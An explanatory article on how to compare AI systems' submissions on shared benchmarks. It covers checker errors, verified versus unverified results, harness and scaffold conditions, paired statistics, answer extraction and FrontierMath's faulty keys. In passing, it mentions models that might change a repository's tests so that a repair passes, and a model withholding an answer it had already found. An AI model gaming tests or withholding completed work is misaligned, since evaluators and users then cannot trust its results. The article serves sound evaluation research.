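# Comparing AI Submissions on a Shared Task and Telling Verified Results from Unverified Ones

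## What it means to compare submissions and call one verified

Comparing AI submissions on a shared task means giving several AI systems the same problem, collecting their submissions, and deciding which results are correct. Researchers do this to rank models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that many systems attempt. Engineers do it to choose among several candidate programs, and mathematicians do it to find out whether any of several machine-written proofs is valid. Software usually makes the decision because there are too many submissions for people to read, but it passes some wrong answers and fails some right ones. Most of the difficulty lies in working out how strongly the software's acceptance of a result supports the claim that the result is correct.

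### The parts of a comparison

A comparison starts with a task specification, the full statement of what a submission must do, which every system receives. Each system (a model plus any tools and controlling software around it) then produces a submission, which can be an answer, a program, a proof or a changed environment, such as a database with a new booking. The harness is the software and procedure that run the systems, collect their submissions and score them. The checker is the part of the harness that accepts or rejects a submission, and its decision is called the verdict. Some checkers compare a submission with an answer key, a stored set of reference answers. Others run a test suite or a proof-checking program, or pass the submission to a human referee or to another model acting as judge.

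Usage varies considerably. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, calls the checker a "grader" and uses "harness" for two things: the evaluation harness, which runs and scores everything, and the agent harness, which lets a model call tools and is therefore part of the system being compared. The guide also separates an agent's report from its result. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the result depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

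### A worked example: the median of a list

Suppose five AI systems must each write a program that returns the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle value once the list is in order. Under the specification, the program must average the middle two values when the length is even, and it may give its answer in any numeric format. The checker has only one test, which runs each program on the list 6, 1, 2 and compares the output with the text "2".

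| Submission | What the program does | Output | Correct? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follows the specification | 2 | Yes | Accepted |
| B | Takes the upper middle value of even-length lists | 2 | No | Accepted |
| C | Follows the specification, prints a decimal | 2.0 | Yes | Rejected |
| D | Returns the mean | 3 | No | Rejected |
| E | Nothing arrived | none | Neither | None |

B is wrong because it returns 4 for the list 6, 1, 2, 4, whose median is 3. The only test uses three numbers and misses this error, so passing B is a false acceptance. C is correct because 2.0 and 2 are the same number and the specification allows either, so failing it because the text differs is a false rejection.

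Three rates describe the checker's performance. The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect submissions that the checker accepts, which is one half here because it accepted B and rejected D. The false rejection rate is the share of correct submissions that it rejects, which is also one half because it rejected C and accepted A. Precision is the share of accepted submissions that are correct, which is one half because A is correct and B is not. The three rates are equal here by coincidence. If eight more systems submitted copies of A's program, the false acceptance rate would stay at one half but precision would rise to nine in ten, because precision also depends on the share of all submissions that are correct (a later section gives the formula).

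The harness would report the right number of correct programs, two out of four, but it would pass one incorrect program and fail one correct one. A total score can be right even when half of the individual verdicts are wrong, which is one reason to look at individual submissions.

Researchers often call these errors false positives and false negatives, but they don't always use the terms the same way. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues had language models judge one another's solutions and defined a false positive as a wrong solution that the judge accepts. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for economic theory, uses the term for the opposite error, a mistaken objection to a sound argument. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this ambiguity.

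Errors like those on B and C occur in real harnesses. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a problem in which a system had to find the parameter values that make a function's maximum equal 3. The full answer was 0 and 2. The system proposed only 2, and the checker passed the submission because 2 worked when substituted into the problem. Substitution tests only the values a system proposes, so it cannot reveal a missing one.

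Checkers can also reject valid answers. Anthropic reports that a checker for CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research results, marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". The model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark, then 95% after a researcher fixed the grading and some faulty tasks and ran the model with less restrictive controlling software. Because these changes were made together, it is unclear how much of the increase came from grading alone. *VerifierBench* (2026) found the same fault in five checkers written by an AI agent. Across three tasks, they failed valid solutions 35 times for using a representation that the task permitted. The paper selected those checkers to explain known failures, so the count does not show how common the fault is.

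A single checker can both reward wrong submissions and penalize correct ones. In *EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of benchmarks that language models build, one task asked for a repaired function that returns the position of the first repeated item in a list. Without running the code, the checker started at 0.1, added 0.45 if the explanation contained enough of the expected keywords, and added another 0.45 if the code contained text matching "return i". A broken function could therefore earn the last 0.45, and a working one that called its index "position" would miss it.

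### Truth, specification and checker

It is easy to confuse what a good submission would actually be with the specification and the checker. The specification is somebody's attempt to describe a good submission in words or formal notation, and the checker is somebody's attempt to enforce the specification. In the median example, the specification is sound and only the checker fails to enforce it fully, but a specification can also fail to describe a good submission correctly.

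Software testers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the ground truth as an imaginary checker that always gives the right answer, and say nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. They call a real checker sound if it accepts only right answers, and complete if it accepts all of them. In general, no checker is both sound and complete.

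A task's specification can be wrong even when its checker is right. OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. In the copy on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, one problem asks for the median of a list and gives 15.0 as the result for -10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20. The median is actually 8, because the middle values are 6 and 10. The problem's own test correctly requires 8.0, so the example contradicts both the task description and the test. A system that followed the example would fail.

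In other cases, the checker is wrong. IFEval is a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, and *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) lists several of its tasks whose checkers do not match their prompts. One prompt requires the letter "o" at least 6 times, but its checker is set to require fewer than 6, so it rejects every submission that follows the prompt and accepts ones that don't.

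Sometimes only an investigation can show which of the three is at fault. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that rebuild old software, reports that three models produced identical currency figures, all of which contradicted the reference answer. The reference included a scale factor that the specification never defined, so no system could have known to produce the scaled figure, even if it was correct.

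Formal methods make the gap between meeting a specification and being correct unusually easy to see, because the proof checker enforces the specification almost perfectly. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the formal specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets that specification, and the proof checker rightly accepts it, even though the correct answer is 7. In the paper's own system for generating proven code, 11.48% of the proven samples on one benchmark and 14.82% on another failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are probably the main cause, but the figures can't confirm this because faulty tests would produce the same failures.

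Formal specifications can accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well models write specifications, reports one that should have required two numbers to share no common factor greater than 1. It checked only that they were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6. Another was so strict that it rejected correct solutions. *SWE-Proof* (2026), on repairing real software with machine-checked proofs, notes that a verified repair does not necessarily resolve the original problem.

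### Verified, refuted and unverified

A verdict is only the checker's decision. To say something about the submission itself takes more care, and three labels cover the cases.

A submission is verified when a named checker has accepted it and the checker's scope and error rate are on record. In the median example, A and B can equally be called verified on the single test, but the test's scope limits that claim to each program printing "2" for one list of odd length. The test doesn't cover even-length lists.

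A submission is refuted when someone has shown it to be wrong by a specific error or counterexample. The list 6, 1, 2, 4 refutes B, whatever the checker decided. The checker rejected both C and D for a text mismatch, which is not enough to refute either. D is refuted because its answer, 3, differs from the true median, 2. Comparing the numbers also clears C. Until someone makes that comparison, both are unverified, meaning that nobody has established whether they are right or wrong, because no adequate check took place or the check was inconclusive.

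Better tests move submissions out of the unverified group, but more slowly than one might expect. HumanEval's problem on computing the median has five tests, which compare numbers instead of text. C would pass all five, B would fail on both even-length lists, and D would fail only two tests, because the mean equals the median for [3, 1, 2, 4, 5], [6, 5] and [5]. A suite of only those three tests would have accepted D, even though it computes the mean instead of the median.

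E is neither verified nor refuted, because there is no answer to check. The program may have crashed, run out of time, or lost its connection to the model's provider. Barr and colleagues allow for this by defining a checker as a partial function, which need not return a verdict on every case. Lu and colleagues discarded any output in which the model had not marked a final answer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, advise evaluators to detect interruptions of outside services and stop the run, so that users of the benchmark learn about them.

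Zhu and colleagues also show that τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, counted an empty reply as success on requests that are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than one built on GPT-4o. A ranking can fairly penalize a system for not giving an answer, but it should count missing answers separately from wrong ones.

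### Why people compare, and which errors they can bear

How much an error matters depends on what the comparison is for. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from a network of public AI bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to settle the purpose first because every later choice depends on it, including how they score and report results. The guide gives the example of hiring, where one firm may want to avoid missing any strong candidate while another may want to avoid letting any weak one through.

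**Ranking systems.** A ranking can survive many wrong verdicts, provided that they fall evenly. Write *p* for the share of a system's submissions that are truly correct, *a* for the false acceptance rate and *r* for the false rejection rate. The harness will then report, on average, a score of

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

If *a* and *r* are the same for every system, and the checker accepts correct work more often than incorrect work (1 − *r* is greater than *a*), a better system still gets a higher expected score. The median checker does not meet that condition. Both of its rates are one half, so every system's expected score is one half regardless of *p*, and any differences in the ranking are due to chance.

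Grading errors do more harm when they affect some submissions more than others, because they can reverse the ranking. Anthropic describes tasks in a benchmark from METR, an independent evaluator, that told agents to reach a stated score but gave credit only for exceeding it. Models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it. Weak tests can also disturb a ranking even when they apply to every submission. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, were incorrect.

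When the goal is to choose one answer to use, a false rejection does little harm as long as another correct submission is accepted. Rejecting C, for example, does no harm if A remains. A false acceptance is more serious because the wrong answer can go straight to the user. Lu and colleagues study the simplest version, in which a model keeps producing solutions until the checker accepts one. As the number of allowed attempts grows, the chance that the accepted solution is correct approaches the checker's precision, and more attempts cannot raise it beyond that.

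**Establishing a new result.** A new theorem or finding has no reference answer to compare it with, and a single false acceptance can mislead everyone who builds on it. A false rejection mostly wastes time, so it makes sense to tolerate many of them. People also most easily mistake "unverified" for "verified" when a result is new. *Theorist Toolbox* uses a second AI system to look for errors in each argument, and warns that an argument which survives has only escaped refutation "on the attempts made". If both systems make the same mistake about a lemma, the error goes undetected. A numerical check can also miss an error, and the author's own simulations in the adversarial run each used only one random seed.

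## Giving every submission the same task and conditions

A difference between two scores reflects the systems only if both ran under the same conditions. These include the wording of the task and each system's computer, tools, budget and number of attempts. Many conditions depend on the scaffold, the software that prompts a model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results to it (Anthropic's guide calls this the agent harness). Changing the scaffold alone can reverse the ranking of two models.

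### A run from start to finish

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes step by step how the research organization runs that benchmark of software repairs. Each model first receives the same kind of text that describes the bug, the repository, the available tools and the token budget (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write), and includes an instruction not to modify the tests. The instruction matters because the repository's own tests determine whether a repair passes. A model that renamed a function and changed the tests to match would fail even if its code were sound. If only one of two models received the instruction, the other could lose points for breaking a rule it was never given.

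The model then works in a fresh container, an isolated software environment, without network access. Epoch AI also deletes the project's version history from after the bug report, because it includes the human fix. A system that could see the fix could copy it, which would give it an unfair advantage over the others.

Even the set of tasks can differ. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The effect is probably small, since dropping 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and only for a model that solved all the others and none of the 16.

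Every model gets a command line and two file editors, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. A harness with only one of the editors might favor the company whose models are used to that editor.

The budget is 2 million tokens of reading and writing, plus 20 million tokens of text that the provider has already processed and stored. A model that exceeds either limit must submit its repository as it stands. If one system had a larger budget, its extra successes might come from the budget alone.

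*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, measured this effect by running six models through one scaffold with unusually large budgets. On FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, though the study used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software repairs, going from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. The two oldest models stopped improving on FrontierMath earlier than the newer ones generally did. A tight budget can therefore hide part of a newer model's lead, even when every model gets the same budget.

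The number of attempts matters as much. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 times per task and counted a question on Humanity's Last Exam as solved if any submission was correct. Counting every submission instead of only the first raised scores by 9.3 points when models got no feedback and by 25.2 points when the harness indicated whether each answer was right. Extra attempts make the test easier and give a system more chances to get a wrong submission past a faulty checker.

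Last, the harness collects the submission. For a software repair, it takes the changed repository, which leaves little to interpret. When the submission is free text, the harness has to find the answer in it first, which causes further errors. Instructions can also conflict at this step. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. The benchmark required agents to return a blank if they could not find the answer, while the scaffold required them to return an answer and set a flag to "false". Some models returned an explanation of why they had no answer, and the harness scored the explanation as their answer.

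### How far the setup moves one model's score

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* collects cases in which the same model scored differently because something other than the model changed. The Decoder's news report on that work, *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, describes the range in Epoch's chart of API providers, the companies that host models and answer requests to them.

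| What changed | Model and benchmark | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Kimi K2 Thinking, SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points |
| Scaffold | GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points |
| Prompt and temperature | gpt-oss, GPQA-Diamond | 74% to 80% |
| Programming interface | MiniMax's model, τ-bench | 23 points, by MiniMax's own report |
| API provider | GLM-4.6, GPQA-Diamond | About 80% to below 40% |

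The prompt and temperature row is the least worrying. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. Four common versions of GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, use different prompts and default temperatures from 0 to 1. But the test has only 198 questions, so a model that gets 77% of them right has a standard error of about 3 points, and chance alone could produce scores from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI saw variation of that size even when it repeated the same setup.

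Differences between providers are harder to dismiss. Epoch AI averaged four runs per provider and found that some refused requests during heavy traffic, some returned empty or truncated answers, and some set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. One provider never received the setting for how much the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Newer models fared worse than established ones, which puts a newly released open model at a disadvantage just when people most want to compare it. However, Epoch tried each question up to three times after errors and counted any remaining error as a wrong answer, so the range for GLM-4.6 reflects both worse answers and missing ones.

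Scores from the same organization can also stop being comparable over time. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI gave the benchmark a new version number, reran key models and removed the older results from its default graph.

### Standardized runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Published scores for agents rarely come from matching setups. Kapoor and colleagues looked at nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had run four or more of the models they had chosen with the same scaffold. They built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to address this problem.

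HAL keeps the scaffold separate from the benchmark. A developer wraps the scaffold in a function that takes a task and returns a submission, and the benchmark supplies the task files and the scoring rule. Developers can then run the same scaffold on different benchmarks and with different models. For large comparisons, HAL starts a separate virtual machine for each task, copies in the files, enforces any time limit, records every model call and its cost, collects the submission and deletes the machine. The team ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000.

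The choice of scaffold can change which model scores higher, as it did on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. When both models used a scaffold called SeeAct, GPT-5 completed 42% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 37%. When both used another called Browser-Use, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40% and GPT-5 completed 32%.

Specialized scaffolds did better than a general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, but the general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons.

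A higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues relied on single runs for most results because repeats cost too much, and a split of 21 to 15 is close to what chance would produce if the setting made no difference. The settings are also hard to match across companies. The software HAL uses to reach the models turns "high" into 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI does not disclose what its levels mean.

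A standardized harness cannot control which version of a model the provider runs. Together AI, which hosts open models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so runs before and after the switch tested different models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to providers, could by default send two calls for the same model to copies compressed to different degrees. Evaluators can reduce these problems by running all the systems in the same period, using a fixed provider and recording the exact model version.

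### One scaffold for all, or the best scaffold for each

"The same conditions" can mean that every model uses an identical scaffold, or that each system uses its best scaffold within the same budget. The choice can greatly change a score. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for one model on a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. In the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects, its best score was 62.7%, for about $26,000. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000.

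Using the same scaffold for every model makes it easier to attribute a difference in results to the models. A shared scaffold is also easier for others to reproduce, and it stops developers from tuning the scaffold to raise their score on one benchmark, a risk that Epoch AI points out. McFadyen and colleagues needed a shared scaffold to compare three generations of models from each of two companies, because giving each newer model a newer scaffold would have mixed progress in models with progress in scaffolds.

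The case for letting each system use its best scaffold is that people use whole systems. A shared scaffold that discards a model's reasoning can hide abilities that customers would get, and the Online Mind2Web results show that a shared scaffold is not necessarily neutral. Epoch AI recommends using a standardized scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to assess the most that current systems can do.

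The second design needs a common budget, and the choice of unit can change the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 offered one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and tokens on three of eight benchmarks, but on only one when they measured dollars instead of tokens. A higher reasoning setting doesn't always cost more. In ARC Prize's standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort, because it finished the games in fewer moves at maximum effort.

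The best-scaffold comparison is more useful to a buyer choosing a product, provided that each developer tunes the scaffold on tasks outside the test. Supporting a claim that one model is better than another requires running both with the same scaffolds, preferably at least two. Having one organizer run all the systems also helps, because nobody then has to rely on each developer's description of its own conditions. The organizers of the mathematics test First Proof did this in some of their tests.

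### Crashes, timeouts and refusals

Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 tasks, gets 72 right, and loses the other 10 because the provider refused its requests. If the harness marks those 10 wrong, the score is 72%, which measures the provider's reliability as well as the system's ability. Leaving them out gives 80%, but this overstates the system's ability if long, difficult tasks are more likely to fail this way. The run establishes only that the score on the full set would have been between 72% and 82%.

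Kapoor and colleagues found that some scaffolds failed silently when they reached a provider's request limit, and the harness then recorded a wrong answer. On three benchmarks, agents ran into a barrier such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. The agents would not necessarily have succeeded without these barriers, since they sometimes ran into them on tasks they solved.

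The usual remedy for an outside failure is to run the task again. McFadyen and colleagues did so whenever a single call to a model exceeded 90 minutes, and Epoch AI does so for its public results until no errors remain, except in extreme cases. The same rule must apply to every system, and reruns must depend on the error, not the verdict. Otherwise, a system that answered wrongly could get an extra attempt. If the specification sets a time limit and the system is too slow to meet it, however, the timeout is a failure at the task, and a rerun would give that system more time than the others had.

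Refusals come from the system itself, so rerunning them until an answer appears would hide behavior that users care about. But scoring them as wrong rewards guessing. On a question with four choices, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average and an abstention earns nothing, so a system that abstains when unsure can rank below one that is no more capable but always guesses. The wording of the task also affects how often systems abstain. On AssistantBench, where the instructions were not to guess, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even after finding the information it needed. If the results list refusals and missing answers separately, readers can apply whichever scoring rule suits their purpose.

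### Repeated runs and paired comparison

Even under identical conditions, a model's answers vary from one run to the next. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose software failures, the coding agent Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs on the same model. A competing agent scored between 66% and 71%, so either could have won a comparison based on one run. With a stronger model, the share of cases that an agent solved in some runs but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.

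The number of tasks also matters. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tests models on 119 Chinese chess positions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 22.1% of them on an average try. On random subsets of ten positions, its score usually fell between 3.3% and 43.3%.

Comparing systems task by task removes some of this noise. Suppose systems A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks once, with these results:

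| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 57 | 13 |
| **A fails** | 3 | 27 |

A scores 70% and B scores 60% on the same 100 tasks. Both systems get the same result on 84 of them, and A wins 13 of the other 16. If the systems were equally good, each of those 16 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. If an analyst instead treated the scores as coming from two unrelated sets of tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 10 ± 13 points, so B might still be the better system.

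The same information gives a narrower interval. Score each task as +1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B succeeds, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.10, and its standard error is

√(13 + 3 − (13 − 3)²/100) / 100 ≈ 0.039.

The 95% interval is therefore about 10 ± 8 points, which excludes zero. The totals alone could not have shown this, because the scores could also have been 70% and 60% if A had won 25 tasks and B had won 15. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

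Each system has to attempt each task several times, because pairing does not remove the luck of a single run. If A succeeds in four of five runs on a task and B in two, the difference for that task is 0.4, and the analyst averages these differences over all the tasks. Five runs on each of 100 tasks still count as 100 tasks, not 500, because repeating a task does not show how the systems would do on others.

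### Usually right and always right

Repeated runs can be used to estimate pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, or pass^*k*, the chance that all of them do. If a system solves a task with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* is *p*^*k*. When *p* is 90%, pass@4 is 99.99% but pass^4 is only 66%.

Real systems show similar gaps. On 17 engineering simulation tasks in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 96.5% for at least one success in three attempts and 77.1% for success in all three. On the Chinese chess positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 38.7% at least once in three tries and 5.9% all three times. Pass@*k* suits a user who can recognize a correct submission and discard the rest, while pass^*k* matters more when software acts on every output without review.

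A few successful runs are weak evidence of reliability, because a prompt with no failures in a small sample may still fail later (*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, 2026). After four successes in four runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 3% takes about 100 successes in a row. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a protocol for testing models on data science, uses roughly that many repeats per prompt.

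*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind built in November 2026, tested 18 models on 544 simple questions about text and images, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each prompt is a single exchange without tools, so scaffolds do not affect the results. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. Their average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%, when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and all the variants in a family. They lost points for inconsistency, since all five could solve every family at least once in four attempts. Across all 18 models, the score for solving a family at least once exceeded the score for solving it consistently by 7.6 to 80.1 points, and 73% of the remaining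 wrong answers involved visual perception.

The benchmark is harder than a random sample of simple questions because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. These figures therefore do not show how often models fail at everyday questions. The benchmark may also be somewhat harder for those five models than for others of equal ability. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit, through December 15, more questions that current models get wrong. Adding these questions would keep the test difficult, but a model's score could fall on an updated version even if the model had not changed.

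## Checking answers against a key

A checker that uses an answer key extracts the final answer from the system's response, decides whether it is equivalent to the stored answer, and records a verdict. Suppose the key for a geometry question is √2 and a system writes a page of working that ends with 2/√2. The checker has to find 2/√2 in the text, determine that it equals √2, and record a pass. Any of these steps can go wrong, and a checker that carries out all three correctly still gives wrong verdicts if the key is wrong.

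### Extracting the answer

Extraction code usually has a parser, which looks for an answer in an expected form such as an option letter, and a fallback, which handles responses in which the parser finds nothing. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) tested both on multiple-choice benchmarks about images. They scored the same stored responses from five small open models under different rules, so any change in a score came from the rules.

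One of the benchmarks, MMAD, covers defects in industrial parts. To a question about whether a part was defective, one model replied only that the object was a nail. MMAD's fallback chooses the option whose spelling is closest to the reply, however poor the match. It chose "Yes", which was the key, so a response that never answered the question scored as correct. The alternative is to mark every unreadable response wrong, and the choice between these two rules moved accuracy by up to 22 points:

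| Model | Responses with no readable letter | Score with closest option | Score with unreadable marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37% | 74.1% | 52.2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 29% | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| The other three models | 0% | No difference | No difference |

MMAD's rule was right on about 72% of Pixtral's unreadable responses, while a coin toss would have been right on about half. The rule tends to pick whichever option looks like a typical answer, and on this benchmark that option is also more often the answer in the key.

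Neither rule correctly identifies the answers the models gave. Human readers labeled 110 of the unreadable responses without seeing the key or any verdict, and found that only 23% committed to an option. In 17%, the model gave the right answer in words, such as a plain "No." The closest-option rule scored 72% of the 110 as correct, and the stricter rule scored none as correct.

Parsers can distort scores more than fallbacks do. The parser for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B).", which is how the models usually wrote it. When the parser missed such an answer, the harness picked an option at random. Accepting both formats raised Llama-3.2-11B's score from 44.8% to 74.3% and moved it from last place to fourth.

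A parser can also pick the wrong letter when a model reasons at length. MMAD's parser found a letter in every response from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, but the model often restated the options before answering. Eleven of MMAD's 13 scoring programs keep the last letter in the response, which gave a score of 78.4%, and the other two keep the first, which gave 68.9%. Counting unreadable responses would not have revealed this error, because there were none.

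Hasan and Lwowski advise benchmark builders to publish the share of unreadable responses, the parser's rule for choosing among several letters, and scores under at least two fallbacks. Better extraction also helps. MathVista, a benchmark of math questions with images, uses a language model to extract the answer first, which cut the effect of its closest-option fallback from 10 points to 0.9. FrontierMath largely avoids the problem by requiring each model to submit a short Python function that returns the answer as an object of a stated type.

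### Deciding whether two answers match

Comparing text exactly wrongly rejects some answers, as the CORE-Bench checker did with "96.12". A harness can instead use fixed rules to convert answers to a standard form before comparing them, or ask a language model whether the answer matches the key. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared the two methods on 339 math questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, with GPT-5 as the judge.

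Fixed rules could check whether an answer matched the key on the 227 questions whose answers are whole numbers. Across 95,072 runs on these questions, the rules extracted a final answer from 70,431 and agreed with the judge on 99.31% of those. In 351 of the 483 disagreements, the judge accepted an answer that the rules rejected. In the other 132, the judge rejected an answer that the rules accepted.

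Most of the disagreements come from answer extraction, even though that split makes the judge look lenient. The judge and the rules disagreed on only 20 of the 44,982 runs in which the model put its answer in a marked box or wrote only the answer. The other 463 disagreements arose where the rules had to take a number from an answer-like phrase or from the last line. In those cases, the rules typically took an intermediate figure from a long derivation, while the judge read the stated answer.

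This is good evidence that the judge can compare whole numbers, which is the easy case because a number like 35 can be written in few ways. The comparison does not cover the remaining 112 questions, which are the reason for using a judge because their answers, such as fractions and symbolic expressions, can be written in many ways. It also leaves out the 26% of runs in which the rules found no answer.

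It is not always clear whether an answer matches the key. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, removed the options from medical exam questions and had a model judge compare free-text answers with the key. An expert with veterinary training reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 49. The other was a borderline pass for an answer that named DNA damage in general, where the key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA. Better matching software would not resolve this disagreement, because whether the answer is correct depends on how specific the question required it to be.

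### Recording the verdict

When checking answers against a key, a harness often has to fit several outcomes into pass or fail. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models statistics exam questions one at a time. Some questions needed a result from an earlier question that the model had not seen, so the sensible response was to decline. The researchers recorded these responses separately from missing ones but counted both as wrong when calculating accuracy.

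On a small benchmark, counting interrupted attempts as wrong can change a score greatly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Grok 4 solved one of the 48 problems on the benchmark's hardest tier, a score of 2%. Network errors or timeouts interrupted its attempts at eight others, and such attempts generally counted as wrong. Solving all eight would have raised the score to 19%.

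### FrontierMath's wrong keys

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced a benchmark with unusually careful safeguards. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and other experts reviewed each one. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. Second reviews of a random sample found errors that needed correction in about 1 problem in 20. At the time, no model could solve more than 2% of the problems, so wrong keys could hardly affect the scores.

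By January 2026, the leading model on Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro, had solved 15 of 48 problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. That month, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. In one, the grader was wrong, and regrading the stored submissions gave a point each to four versions of GPT-5.2 and to GPT-5 Pro. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. Epoch AI reran only models that already scored above 10%, so weaker models could not gain from the second fix.

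One problem on this tier is worth 2.1 points, which was also the gap between Gemini 3 Pro (19%) and GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting (17%). Gemini 3 Pro gained nothing from either fix, so one bad grader was enough to affect the ranking near the top.

Epoch AI also corrected the statement of a public sample problem. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as printed, so a mismatch with the key did not show that they were wrong.

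On May 11, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, and promised new scores after people had checked them. It released version 2 on June 12, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the changes:

| Part of the benchmark | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after |
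|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The 147 faulty problems make up 42% of the original 350. The share with wrong keys may be lower, because the count covers any error in a problem, and the January fixes show that the fault can lie in the statement or the grader.

The gap between 5% and 42% is hard to explain by chance. If errors were as common in the 2024 problems as in the final 350, the second reviewers caught only about one in eight. Random sampling reduces the risk of choosing unrepresentative problems, but it doesn't correct for errors that reviewers miss, and thoroughly checking one of these answers could take a specialist days. The later problems may also have had more errors, or the 2026 review may have counted faults that the earlier reviewers would have accepted.

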